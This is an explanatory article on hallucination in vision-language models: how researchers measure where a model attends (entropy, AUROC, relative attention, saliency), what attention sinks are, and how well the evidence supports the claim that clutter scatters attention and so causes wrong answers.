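# Hallucination in vision-language models as a failure of attention to task-relevant image regions

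## What does it mean to say that a model hallucinated because it attended to the wrong place?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. Researchers say the model hallucinates when its output has no support in the image, as when it mentions a bench that is not there or calls a blue kite red. One of several proposed explanations concerns attention, the step in which a model mixes information from different parts of its input. On this account, clutter, noise or irrelevant objects draw attention away from the relevant region, the part of the image that holds the evidence, causing the wrong answer.

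The word "attention" suggests a gaze, which makes the explanation sound more obvious than it is. In a model, attention is a calculation that produces many sets of numbers at once, so "the wrong place" has a definite meaning only after someone specifies which sets to examine.

### From patches to visual tokens

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a chain of three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of fixed size, 16 by 16 pixels in an example from the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The projector converts these vectors to the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a sequence of visual tokens, each representing a patch, together with the tokens of the question.

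Models differ a good deal in how many visual tokens they use. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small object may share its token with a lot of background. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that much of the hallucination research relies on, uses 576 tokens per image (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token, and its total grows with the resolution (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). High resolution quickly increases the computation needed. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) give the example of a 4K photograph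 that becomes about 8,100 visual tokens, where a kite covers only a handful of them.

A visual token holds information from more than its own patch of the image, because the encoder uses attention to exchange information between patches before the language model receives anything. In a photo of a kite, the token at the kite's position therefore holds some information about the sky around it, and other tokens may hold some about the kite. An attention map displays the language model's attention weights on the visual tokens over the image. It shows the positions from which the language model took information, but it cannot show which pixels that information originally came from.

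### How text tokens draw on the image

The rule goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. From each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query $q$, it takes the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ that this token may draw on and computes a score, which is high when query and key match well:

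$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights determine how much of each value vector $v_j$ goes into the result:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The attention weights each lie between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. In the models that Kang and colleagues describe, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Since the question comes after the image, the words of the question and answer can draw on the visual tokens, but the visual tokens cannot draw on the question.

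Suppose an image has four patches. The relevant patch has a score of 2 and the other three have a score of 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the relevant patch gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 2.72), or about 0.48. A fifth patch might also have a score of 2 because it contains an object that resembles the one in question. Adding it increases the denominator by 7.39 and lowers the relevant patch's weight to about 0.32. The relevant patch keeps the same score and value vector, and it still outweighs each background patch by the same factor. Its weight drops only because the weights have to sum to 1.

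This is a simple example of the attention explanation, and it leaves many questions unanswered. Whether the drop in the relevant patch's weight does any harm depends on the value vectors. The answer may flip if the fifth patch contributes "red" where the relevant patch contributes "blue", but it may survive if the fifth patch's value vector is close to zero. Kang and colleagues found visual tokens of roughly this harmless kind, known as attention sinks, which receive high weights whatever the question. The model's design matters too. In LLaVA-1.5 the number of visual tokens is fixed, so a new object replaces a patch of background instead of adding a patch. With scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the relevant patch keeps a weight of about 0.37.

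Gemma 3 represents an image with 256 tokens. If the relevant token still has a score of 2 and the other 255 each have a score of 1, its weight falls to about 0.01. To get back to 0.48, it would need a score of about 6.4. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of items *n* grows. This result concerns the limit, and nothing prevents a trained model from producing a score of 6.4, so the theorem is only a reason to look for the problem in large images.

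A real model also repeats this calculation many times. Each of its layers contains several heads, which run the calculation in parallel with separately learned queries, keys and values. The layer adds their outputs to the token's vector, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer. Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Wang and colleagues study in *Look at Where You Think*, has eight layers of ordinary attention with 16 heads each, so every word of an answer has 128 sets of attention weights. Its remaining layers have no attention weights and instead compress the preceding input into a state of fixed size. *TokenGate* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B.

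Information about the image can therefore reach the answer by a route that no attention map shows. Even when every layer uses ordinary attention, the representation of a word in the question might come to include the kite's colour in an early layer, and the answer might later get the colour from that word rather than from the image. Anyone who claims that a model attended to the wrong place has to specify a token, a layer and a head, or a rule for averaging over them.

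### Which wrong answers are hallucinations

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated output as one that contains at least one claim that is false against a stated reference. For a question about a picture, the reference is the picture. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly wider definition, which covers information in the response that does not exist in the visual input. If hallucination includes any output the image does not support, a model that names a stranger's employer from a photograph with no clue to it has hallucinated, even if the guess is right. The wider definition is more useful here because the question is whether the model used the image.

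Hallucinations include invented objects, but the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) also lists wrong attributes, such as colour, and wrong relations between objects that are in the image. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) uses similar categories. The attention explanation is easier to apply to a wrong colour than to a wrong relation, because the evidence for a colour is in one place, while the evidence for a relation between two objects is in at least two.

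Many wrong answers are not hallucinations. A model may reach its length limit before giving an answer, or describe the picture correctly and then select the wrong option. It may also leave an object out of a caption, which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) treats as a separate failure because nobody expects a caption to list everything. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark for text models, likewise treats hallucinations as only one kind of error. Much of the research on attention reports only accuracy, which does not distinguish hallucinations from these other failures.

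Two tests try to isolate hallucination, and both deal only with objects. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the older one, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). The model writes a caption. A program then picks out every word for one of 80 kinds of object and checks it against what human annotators marked or mentioned in the same photograph. The photographs come from MSCOCO, a large annotated collection. The test yields two figures:

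$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one of their examples, the caption puts a woman with a cell phone on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the caption's three objects is invented, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

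A method can appear to reduce hallucination on CHAIR merely by making captions shorter. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested the original LLaVA with two nearly identical requests. When they asked for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", the captions became about 40% longer and the figure rose to 62.7%. Researchers still use CHAIR; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

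Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to get around this. It consists of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 MSCOCO images. For each image, three questions are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent. Its three versions differ only in the absent objects. The random version uses randomly chosen objects, the popular version uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear with those in the image.

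Early models did badly on POPE partly because they tended to answer "yes" whatever the question, a problem that has little to do with vision. LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in every version of the test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that another model of the time, mPLUG-Owl, said "yes" to over 80% of questions about absent objects, yet only about a tenth of its descriptions then mentioned the object. Li and colleagues had reported close agreement between POPE answers and captions, but they had checked the opposite direction. Objects that a model put in its captions nearly always got a "yes", and objects that got a "no" hardly ever appeared in captions. The two findings are compatible because a model says "yes" to the objects it would invent unprompted and also to many others out of a general tendency to agree. A false "yes" caused by that tendency is not evidence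 about the model's attention.

Many recent models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions in POPE correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder set of images for this reason. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked POPE's labels by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, with further cases too ambiguous to call. POPE is still used, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), but label errors on this scale make a gain of a point or two hard to interpret.

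### Visual noise, and the two links

"Visual noise" loosely refers to visual content that does not help answer the question, and it covers things that act quite differently. Pixel noise, such as blur or random speckle, degrades the image itself. Clutter is the dense texture, colour or crowd of objects already in a natural photograph. A distractor is an irrelevant object, text or image that an experimenter adds without changing the correct answer.

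In the worked example, a distractor is the fifth patch, and clutter is a large number of background patches with middling scores. Pixel noise may cause errors before attention is involved, because it can degrade the relevant patch too. If blur has made a word illegible, perfect attention to that word will not help. Even a distractor's effect is less isolated than the arithmetic suggests, since the encoder mixes information across patches and a new object in one corner can slightly alter the tokens everywhere else.

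According to the attention explanation, visual noise changes where the model attends, and this change makes the answer wrong. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*. They measure clutter by edge density and colour variety, and report that it is associated with more dispersed attention (higher attention entropy), which is in turn associated with lower accuracy.

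Both of these are correlations, and other explanations are possible. A photograph of a crowded shop shelf is cluttered, but it also tends to contain small print, which is hard to read wherever the model attends. Dispersed attention could also result from a failure to recognise the object, since a model may spread its attention weights when nothing matches.

To show that noise shifts attention away from a known relevant region, a researcher needs to compare the same image and question with and without the noise and measure a fall in that region's share of the attention weights. To show that attention affects the answer, the researcher needs to intervene on the model while holding the image fixed, with a comparable intervention elsewhere as a control. *Look at Where You Think* reports two controlled experiments. Masking the relevant region lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 22.1 percentage points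 more than masking an equal area elsewhere. This shows that the answers depend on the region, which the attention explanation requires, but it doesn't test that explanation. Switching off the four heads that attend most strongly to relevant regions lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. This is evidence that correct answers depend on those heads, but it doesn't show that the model's ordinary mistakes happen because those heads attend to the wrong place. Showing that would require redirecting attention in cases the model gets wrong and finding that it then answers correctly.

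Even strong evidence for both links would not quite settle the matter, because noise might shift attention only a little and do most of its harm through the encoder. The decisive experiment would be to add the noise, hold the attention weights at their noise-free values, and measure how much of the damage disappears.

There are three main rival explanations. The model may attend too little to the image as a whole and too much to text, a tendency for which Kang and colleagues cite several studies. Its language priors, or expectations about what is likely to be said, may override the image. In the study by Rohrbach and colleagues, for example, a captioning model mentioned a nonexistent fork when describing a plate of broccoli. Or the model may attend to the right region but misread it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing earlier work in which models located the evidence but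 still answered wrongly.

### Questions about absent objects

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork in an image that has none. The evidence for the correct answer is that every patch lacks a fork, so the relevant region is the whole image or nothing in particular. An attention map can still show how widely the weights spread and which objects received most of them. But there is no distinct relevant region whose share of attention could be measured, so "the wrong place" has no clear meaning. A researcher can pick a substitute region, such as a knife that the model may have mistaken for a fork. Sometimes that will be persuasive, but it means choosing the region after seeing the answer.

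Half of the questions in POPE are about objects that are absent from the image, so there is no correct region to compare the model's attention map with. This half matters more for the study of hallucination, because a model that wrongly answers "yes" has invented an object, while a model that wrongly answers "no" in the other half has overlooked one. CHAIR has the same problem throughout, because every object it counts as hallucinated is missing from the image. Questions about the attributes of visible objects avoid the problem. If a model says that a blue kite is red, it has hallucinated, but the kite is in the image and an annotator can draw a box around it.

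## How do researchers measure where a model is attending?

Suppose a model calls a blue kite red. To find out whether it attended to the kite, a researcher first has to reduce its many sets of attention weights to one map, usually by picking a layer and averaging over its heads. There are several ways to then reduce the map to a number, and two of the most common don't use an annotated box around the object.

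### How much attention, and how concentrated

The crudest measure is the total attention on the image, which is the sum of the weights on the set $V$ of visual tokens:

$$M = \sum_{j \in V} \alpha_j$$

One measure is the total attention weight that a head gives to image tokens, with the remainder going to text. Kang and colleagues use this total as a filter and discard any head that gives the image less than 0.2. The total can be high just because an image contributes so many tokens. A model that spread its attention evenly over 576 visual tokens and 60 text tokens would give the image 91% of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, correct for this by dividing the average weight of an image token by the average weight of all tokens in the input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens got less attention on average than text tokens in every layer, although deeper layers gave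 them relatively more. Neither measure shows where in the image the attention went.

Attention entropy measures how concentrated the map is. The researcher rescales the weights on the $n$ visual tokens so that they sum to 1, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the rescaled weight of token $j$. Take an image of four patches with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first patch contributes 0.25 to the sum and each of the others 0.23, so the entropy is 0.94. An even split would give 1.39, the maximum for four patches, and putting all the weight on one patch would give 0. The entropy is 0.94 whichever patch has the 0.7. It cannot distinguish a model that attends to the kite from one that attends just as firmly to a tree.

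The maximum entropy of attention over an image is $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of image tokens, so entropy values depend on image size. The maximum is 6.36 for the 576 tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and 9.00 for a photograph that becomes 8,100 tokens. Dividing by the maximum reduces this effect but does not remove it. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a quarter of the image, the entropy is 78% of the maximum with 576 tokens and 85% with 8,100. The difference between the maximum and the entropy is 1.39 in both cases.

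Attention entropy also depends on which tokens are included. *TokenPenalty* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes it over the whole sequence, including text, and associates low entropy with hallucination. Ge and colleagues associated high entropy with lower accuracy. Both could be right, because low entropy may mean either that the model is attending to the relevant image region or that a single useless token is receiving most of the attention weight.

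### Comparing the map with an annotated region

With a box around the kite, the obvious measure is the relevant region's share of the attention on the image. Liu, Chen and colleagues use a different one, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They label a patch as evidence if it overlaps the annotated region. The AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other patch, with ties counting half:

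$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in E} \sum_{j \in N} \left( \mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j] \right)$$

Here $E$ is the set of evidence patches and $N$ the set of all other patches. Chance is 0.5. The three measures come apart even with four patches, where the kite is in the first:

| Weights | Entropy | Kite's share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
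| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The third map is almost flat, yet its AUROC is perfect because AUROC depends only on the order of the weights. For the same reason, a few stray patches barely change it. If six of 576 tokens cover the kite and outrank every background token except one, the AUROC is 0.998, even if that one token receives half of the attention. AUROC is therefore useful for finding the layers that locate evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues use it this way and got stable results with about 100 annotated examples. However, it is a poor measure of whether the kite received enough weight to affect the answer.

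Another approach starts from the fact that some patches get a lot of attention whatever the question. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, run the model twice on the same image, once with the question $q$ and once with a generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." Dividing the first map by the second, patch by patch, gives the relative attention:

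$$A^{\text{rel}}_j = \frac{A_j(q)}{A_j(q')}$$

The attention ratio then compares the annotated box $B$ with all boxes $B'$ of the same size:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A^{\text{rel}}_j}{\text{average over } B' \text{ of } \sum_{j \in B'} A^{\text{rel}}_j}$$

Suppose four patches have attention weights of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 under the question, and 0.60, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10 under the generic instruction. The kite is in the second patch, where the raw weight of 0.20 is below the average of 0.25. Dividing the question's weights by the generic instruction's gives relative attention of 0.83, 4.0, 0.8 and 1.0. The kite's relative attention is 2.4 times the average, so its attention ratio is 2.4. By Markov's inequality, at most 41% of the boxes in an image can have a ratio this high.

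The division removes the absolute amount of attention, so a patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 also has a relative attention of 4, although it contributes almost nothing. The measure is also weak when the kite is the main subject of the photograph, because the generic instruction will probably draw attention to it too. This pulls the relative attention towards 1 even if the model attends to the kite both times. Relative attention therefore shows how the question changed the map, which is not quite the same as where the model attended.

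Some older models, such as BLIP-2, need an extra step because they compress the image into tokens that don't correspond to particular patches. For these models, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* multiplies the attention on each of these tokens by that token's attention to the encoder's patches.

### Bringing in the answer

None of these measures takes account of what the model answered. Gradient-weighted saliency does so by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes slightly. In the version that Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues use, the output is $\ell$, the logarithm of the probability of the model's top choice for the first token of its answer:

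$$\tilde{A}_j = A_j \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_j}\right)$$

Saliency can differ sharply from the attention weight alone. A head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$, so the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the weight on token $j$ is $g \cdot v_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the head's output. If a token's value vector is close to zero, its saliency is close to zero even if its weight is large. A patch with a weight of 0.7 and a gradient of 0.05 has a saliency of 0.035, which is lower than the 0.2 of a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2.

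Researchers use the term "saliency" for different measures. The formula above sets negative gradients to zero, which removes tokens that lower the model's confidence in its answer. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the absolute value instead, so tokens that lower confidence can score as highly as those that raise it. They also apply the measure to the words the model has already written, so the drop in their title refers to a weakening link between a new word and the earlier output, not a loss of attention to the image.

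Saliency also has limits. It describes the effect of a small change in a weight, which may not match the effect of removing the token. When the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of $\ell$ is close to zero for every token. Saliency is measured for the answer the model gave, so if that answer is "red", high saliency marks the patches that support "red", which may be far from the kite.

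### The choice of layer, head and token

The choice of layer can change the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, with no clear pattern, and layers 16 to 26, which they call deep layers, concentrated on the annotated evidence. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and late layers produce nearly the same map for any prompt, while the maps from middle layers change with the prompt. These findings conflict less than the terms "deep" and "middle" suggest, because LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and layer 16 is in the middle. The choice of layer matters less for some measures than for others. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* uses relative attention to decide which part of an image to enlarge. Averaging over all layers instead of using one selected layer changed accuracy on TextVQA, a set of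 questions about text in photographs, from 55.2% to 55.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45.4% to 44.4% for the older InstructBLIP.

Averaging attention over heads can hide where individual heads attend. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show two attention maps for LLaVA-1.5 as it produces the word "phone". The average of all heads is scattered over the background, while the selected heads concentrate on the phone. But the researchers selected those heads for their attention to image content when the model names objects that are present. Maps from heads chosen this way will tend to look well directed, so they are weak evidence about the model as a whole.

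Last, researchers choose the reading token, the token whose attention they measure. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* uses the token that starts the answer. Other studies average over the question or use the words of the answer. An average over the question "What colour is the kite?" includes the word "What", whose attention cannot depend on which object the question asks about because "What" comes before "kite". Within answers, Kang and colleagues found that more heads focused on image content at the first part of "Subway" than at the word "in", which a model can predict without the image. A model chooses each word using the vector at the position before it, so attention read from the word "red" itself describes what happened after the model had chosen "red".

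### Visual attention sinks

Attention sinks are the most serious obstacle to reading an attention map. Kang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to the same few background patches whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". Text-only language models similarly give high weights to the start-of-text token and some punctuation.

Kang and colleagues traced the two to a common cause. Inside the model, each token is a long vector, and in sink tokens a few fixed entries become enormous, a phenomenon known as massive activation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, for visual sinks and for the opening marker alike. They are also the entries that earlier work had found in Llama 2, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5-7B builds. This gives a test for sinks that does not use attention at all. For a token with vector $x$ of length $D$, and the set $S$ of these special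 entries, the score is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20, meaning that a special entry in its vector is at least 20 times the typical (root-mean-square) size of the vector's entries. Kang and colleagues chose this threshold after plotting score against attention for 100 questions and finding that the high-attention tokens fell into two separate groups. Sinks appear by the second layer and persist to the last. On the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens, so location alone is a weak clue to whether a token is a sink.

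To test whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention connections. They set the scores between text tokens and sink tokens to minus infinity, which made the sinks' softmax weights exactly zero. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens in each layer. On POPE, blocking the sinks barely affected LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance, while blocking random tokens lowered it significantly. Consistent with this, the vector that a token adds to a head's output, which combines its attention weight with its value vector, was much shorter for sinks than for other visual tokens.

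Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the control is not ideal. They drew new random tokens in every layer, while the sinks stay largely the same across layers, so the random condition affected many more parts of the image. This may partly explain why removing a handful of 576 tokens did so much damage. The model was also never trained with weights set to zero.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer models. They define a visual sink as an image token that gets at least 100 times the attention it would get under an even split and lies outside the box around the object in question. In each model they also identify a text sink, the text token that gets the most attention. The visual sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. This alignment identified sinks in all seven models that had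 strong ones, whereas the overall size of a token's vector failed to do so in some model families. The alignment is also a cause of the attention, since giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share of the attention on the image to between 91% and 97%.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues then removed the sinks by changing only that component of their keys, which leaves their content in place. The questions come from V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs:

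| Model | Most-attended image token is in the target box | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, the edit changed the attention map drastically but hardly changed the answers. Attention on the target box did not rise, because the weight that the image sinks had held went back to the text sink. The target ranked first only because the image sinks no longer outranked it. Before the edit, these sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Someone reading the original maps might have concluded that background clutter had distracted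 the model on every question, including the ones it answered correctly.

Gemma 4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the text sink is too far back for the question tokens to attend to it. Some image tokens act as sinks instead, but these have value vectors of ordinary size and do affect the output. Even in this model, the edit mostly failed to clear the map.

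Researchers disagree about whether sinks are otherwise useless. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) distinguishes sinks that arise in the vision encoder from those in the language model, and argues that the encoder's sinks carry high-level information about the image. *TokenPenalty* reports that moving attention away from sinks helps with short answers but harms long captions. That finding concerns redistribution, so it doesn't show that the sinks themselves held the missing information. Sinks may also have an indirect influence. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) finds that ordinary tokens have a component along the same key direction as the sinks, and that this component helps determine how attention divides between the image and the question.

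Chen, Li and colleagues look for such tokens with a different method, the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into a word by passing it through the model's output layer. Applying it at every layer gives each visual token a sequence of words. For a patch that shows a phone, the words are nonsense at first, and words such as "phone" appear after about layer 20. Certain background patches instead yield the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer. Chen, Li and colleagues list the words that dominate these repetitive sequences, and call a token inert when a large enough part of its sequence consists of words on the list.

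About 1% of visual tokens are inert, or around six per image in LLaVA-1.5. More than 75% of them are among the 5% of tokens that receive the most attention, partly because attention is a factor in the score used to identify them. Blocking inert tokens had a negligible effect on POPE, as did blocking Kang and colleagues' sinks. The two sets overlap, but 43% of inert tokens do not meet the activation criterion for sinks. In the phone image, two of the five background tokens that persistently attracted attention had no unusual values in entries 1415 and 2533. A researcher who removes sinks with one method may therefore leave others in the attention map.

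### Does a high weight mean influence on the answer?

Sinks are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that attention weights may not show which inputs a model relies on. Researchers had already debated this for text models, and *AnswerMap* (2026) traces the debate to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that attention is only a noisy guide to which inputs matter.

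The first result is easy to reproduce by hand. If two patches of sky have identical value vectors, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 give exactly the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.7, even though the attention maps differ. A reasonable objection is that the existence of alternative weights does not show that the actual weights did nothing. If the two patches had held "red" and "blue", swapping the weights could have changed the answer. Researchers can't tell from the map alone whether a weight mattered, so they have to intervene and check whether the output changes.

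*AnswerMap* tests attention maps by deleting parts of the image. It takes questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly, greys out the eighth of the image with the highest attention, and asks them again. On TextVQA, this changed 18.8% of the answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region of the same size. Deleting regions chosen by a gradient-based method changed 36.8%. Deleting regions chosen by occlusion, which covers one cell of the image at a time and records the effect on the answer, changed 48.8%, although a deletion test favours a method that itself works by deletion. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, deleting the most-attended region changed 3.0% of the answers, fewer than the 4.5% for a random region.

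Attention looks nearly useless in these figures, but much of the reason may be sinks, which *AnswerMap* does not remove first. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks took 73% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. Other systems give very different results. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated component for locating visual evidence. Masking the regions that component attended to lowered accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. How closely attention tracks influence evidently depends on the model and on which attention weights a researcher reads.

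A large effect in a deletion test shows only that the answer depends on the deleted pixels. The encoder may already have copied their information to other tokens, and the model may be attending to those instead. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores individual internal vectors to see which ones bring back the answer. The most influential visual tokens were often outside the target region. A model could therefore give little attention to the box around a kite and still get the kite's colour from the surrounding tokens.

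## Do clutter and pixel noise scatter a model's attention?

The best-known evidence that clutter scatters attention is the correlational study by Ge and colleagues. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on TextVQA and compared attention entropy with two measures of clutter. Texture complexity is the share of pixels that lie on an edge, according to a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. For colour complexity, they sort the pixels into 180 bins by hue and compute how evenly the pixels fill the bins:

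$$C = -\frac{1}{\ln 180}\sum_{b} \rho_b \ln \rho_b$$

Here $\rho_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The score is 0 for an image with one hue, 0.13 for an even split between two hues, and 1 for an even spread over all 180 hues.

Both measures are rough. Printed text is full of edges, so on TextVQA some of the texture is evidence rather than clutter. Hue doesn't reflect how strong a colour is, so a grey wall with faint random tints can score as high as a shelf of bright bottles.

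Ge and colleagues measured entropy at the last step of the answer and averaged it over a range of layers. They divided each complexity scale into intervals of a tenth and found that average entropy rose steadily with both texture and colour complexity. When they grouped the questions by entropy, accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8.

Averaging within intervals can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose 5,000 questions fall evenly into ten intervals, and complexity and entropy correlate at only 0.1 across individual questions. Complexity would then account for 1% of the variation in entropy, yet the ten averages would still correlate at about 0.9. The plots therefore support a trend, but they can't show how well clutter predicts a model's attention on a given image.

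The fall in accuracy is also modest, with the error rate rising from about 24% in the most focused group to 35% in the most dispersed one. Even if dispersion caused the entire difference, making attention in the most dispersed group as focused as in the most focused one would still leave about two-thirds of its errors. Testing whether it did would require matching the questions on text size and the number of other words in view, because clutter often comes with small print. Ge and colleagues instead built a method that masks the background and enlarges what is left, which changes the image as well as the attention.

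### A problem with the entropy values

The reported entropies seem inconsistent with the reported image size. An entropy of 5.1 corresponds to even attention over 164 tokens, and 6.8 to even attention over 898. Ge and colleagues state that the Qwen models in their experiments process images at 448 by 448 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL divides an image of that size into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then merges each two-by-two group of patches into one visual token, leaving 256 tokens. The entropy of attention over 256 tokens cannot exceed 5.55.

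The appendix gives 1,024 as a typical number of visual tokens, which would raise the maximum to 6.93. That may be the count before merging, or the entropy study, for which Ge and colleagues give no separate input size, may have used larger images. Another number in the appendix supports the larger-image explanation. For 500 TextVQA images and the 7B version of the model, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.81 between the attention and an even spread. This divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so the entropy would be 4.73 with 256 tokens, below the whole range in the accuracy plot, and 6.12 with 1,024 tokens, well inside that range.

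A third possibility is that the weights in Ge and colleagues' entropy formula are ratios like those in relative attention, since the researchers describe the weights as "contrasted". Such ratios need not sum to 1. Unless the researchers rescaled them, the maximum of $\ln n$ doesn't apply and the result is not an entropy in the usual sense.

If every image had the same number of tokens, image size cannot explain the correlation. If the model received the photographs at their original sizes, size might explain part of it. A square image 1,024 pixels wide becomes about 1,369 tokens, and a widescreen image of the same width becomes about 777. Their maximum entropies differ by 0.57, a third of the range from 5.1 to 6.8. For size alone to produce the whole range, the largest images would need 5.5 times as many tokens as the smallest.

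It is also unclear which way image size would bias the results. Higher resolution usually makes text easier to read, so larger images should have higher entropy and higher accuracy, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found. Size is also unlikely to explain the link with texture, because doubling a picture's width and height roughly doubles the number of edge pixels but quadruples the total, which roughly halves its texture complexity. The larger photographs in the dataset could still be busier or contain smaller text. Plotting accuracy against the gap between entropy and its maximum would remove most of this uncertainty, and the appendix shows that Ge and colleagues could have calculated that gap.

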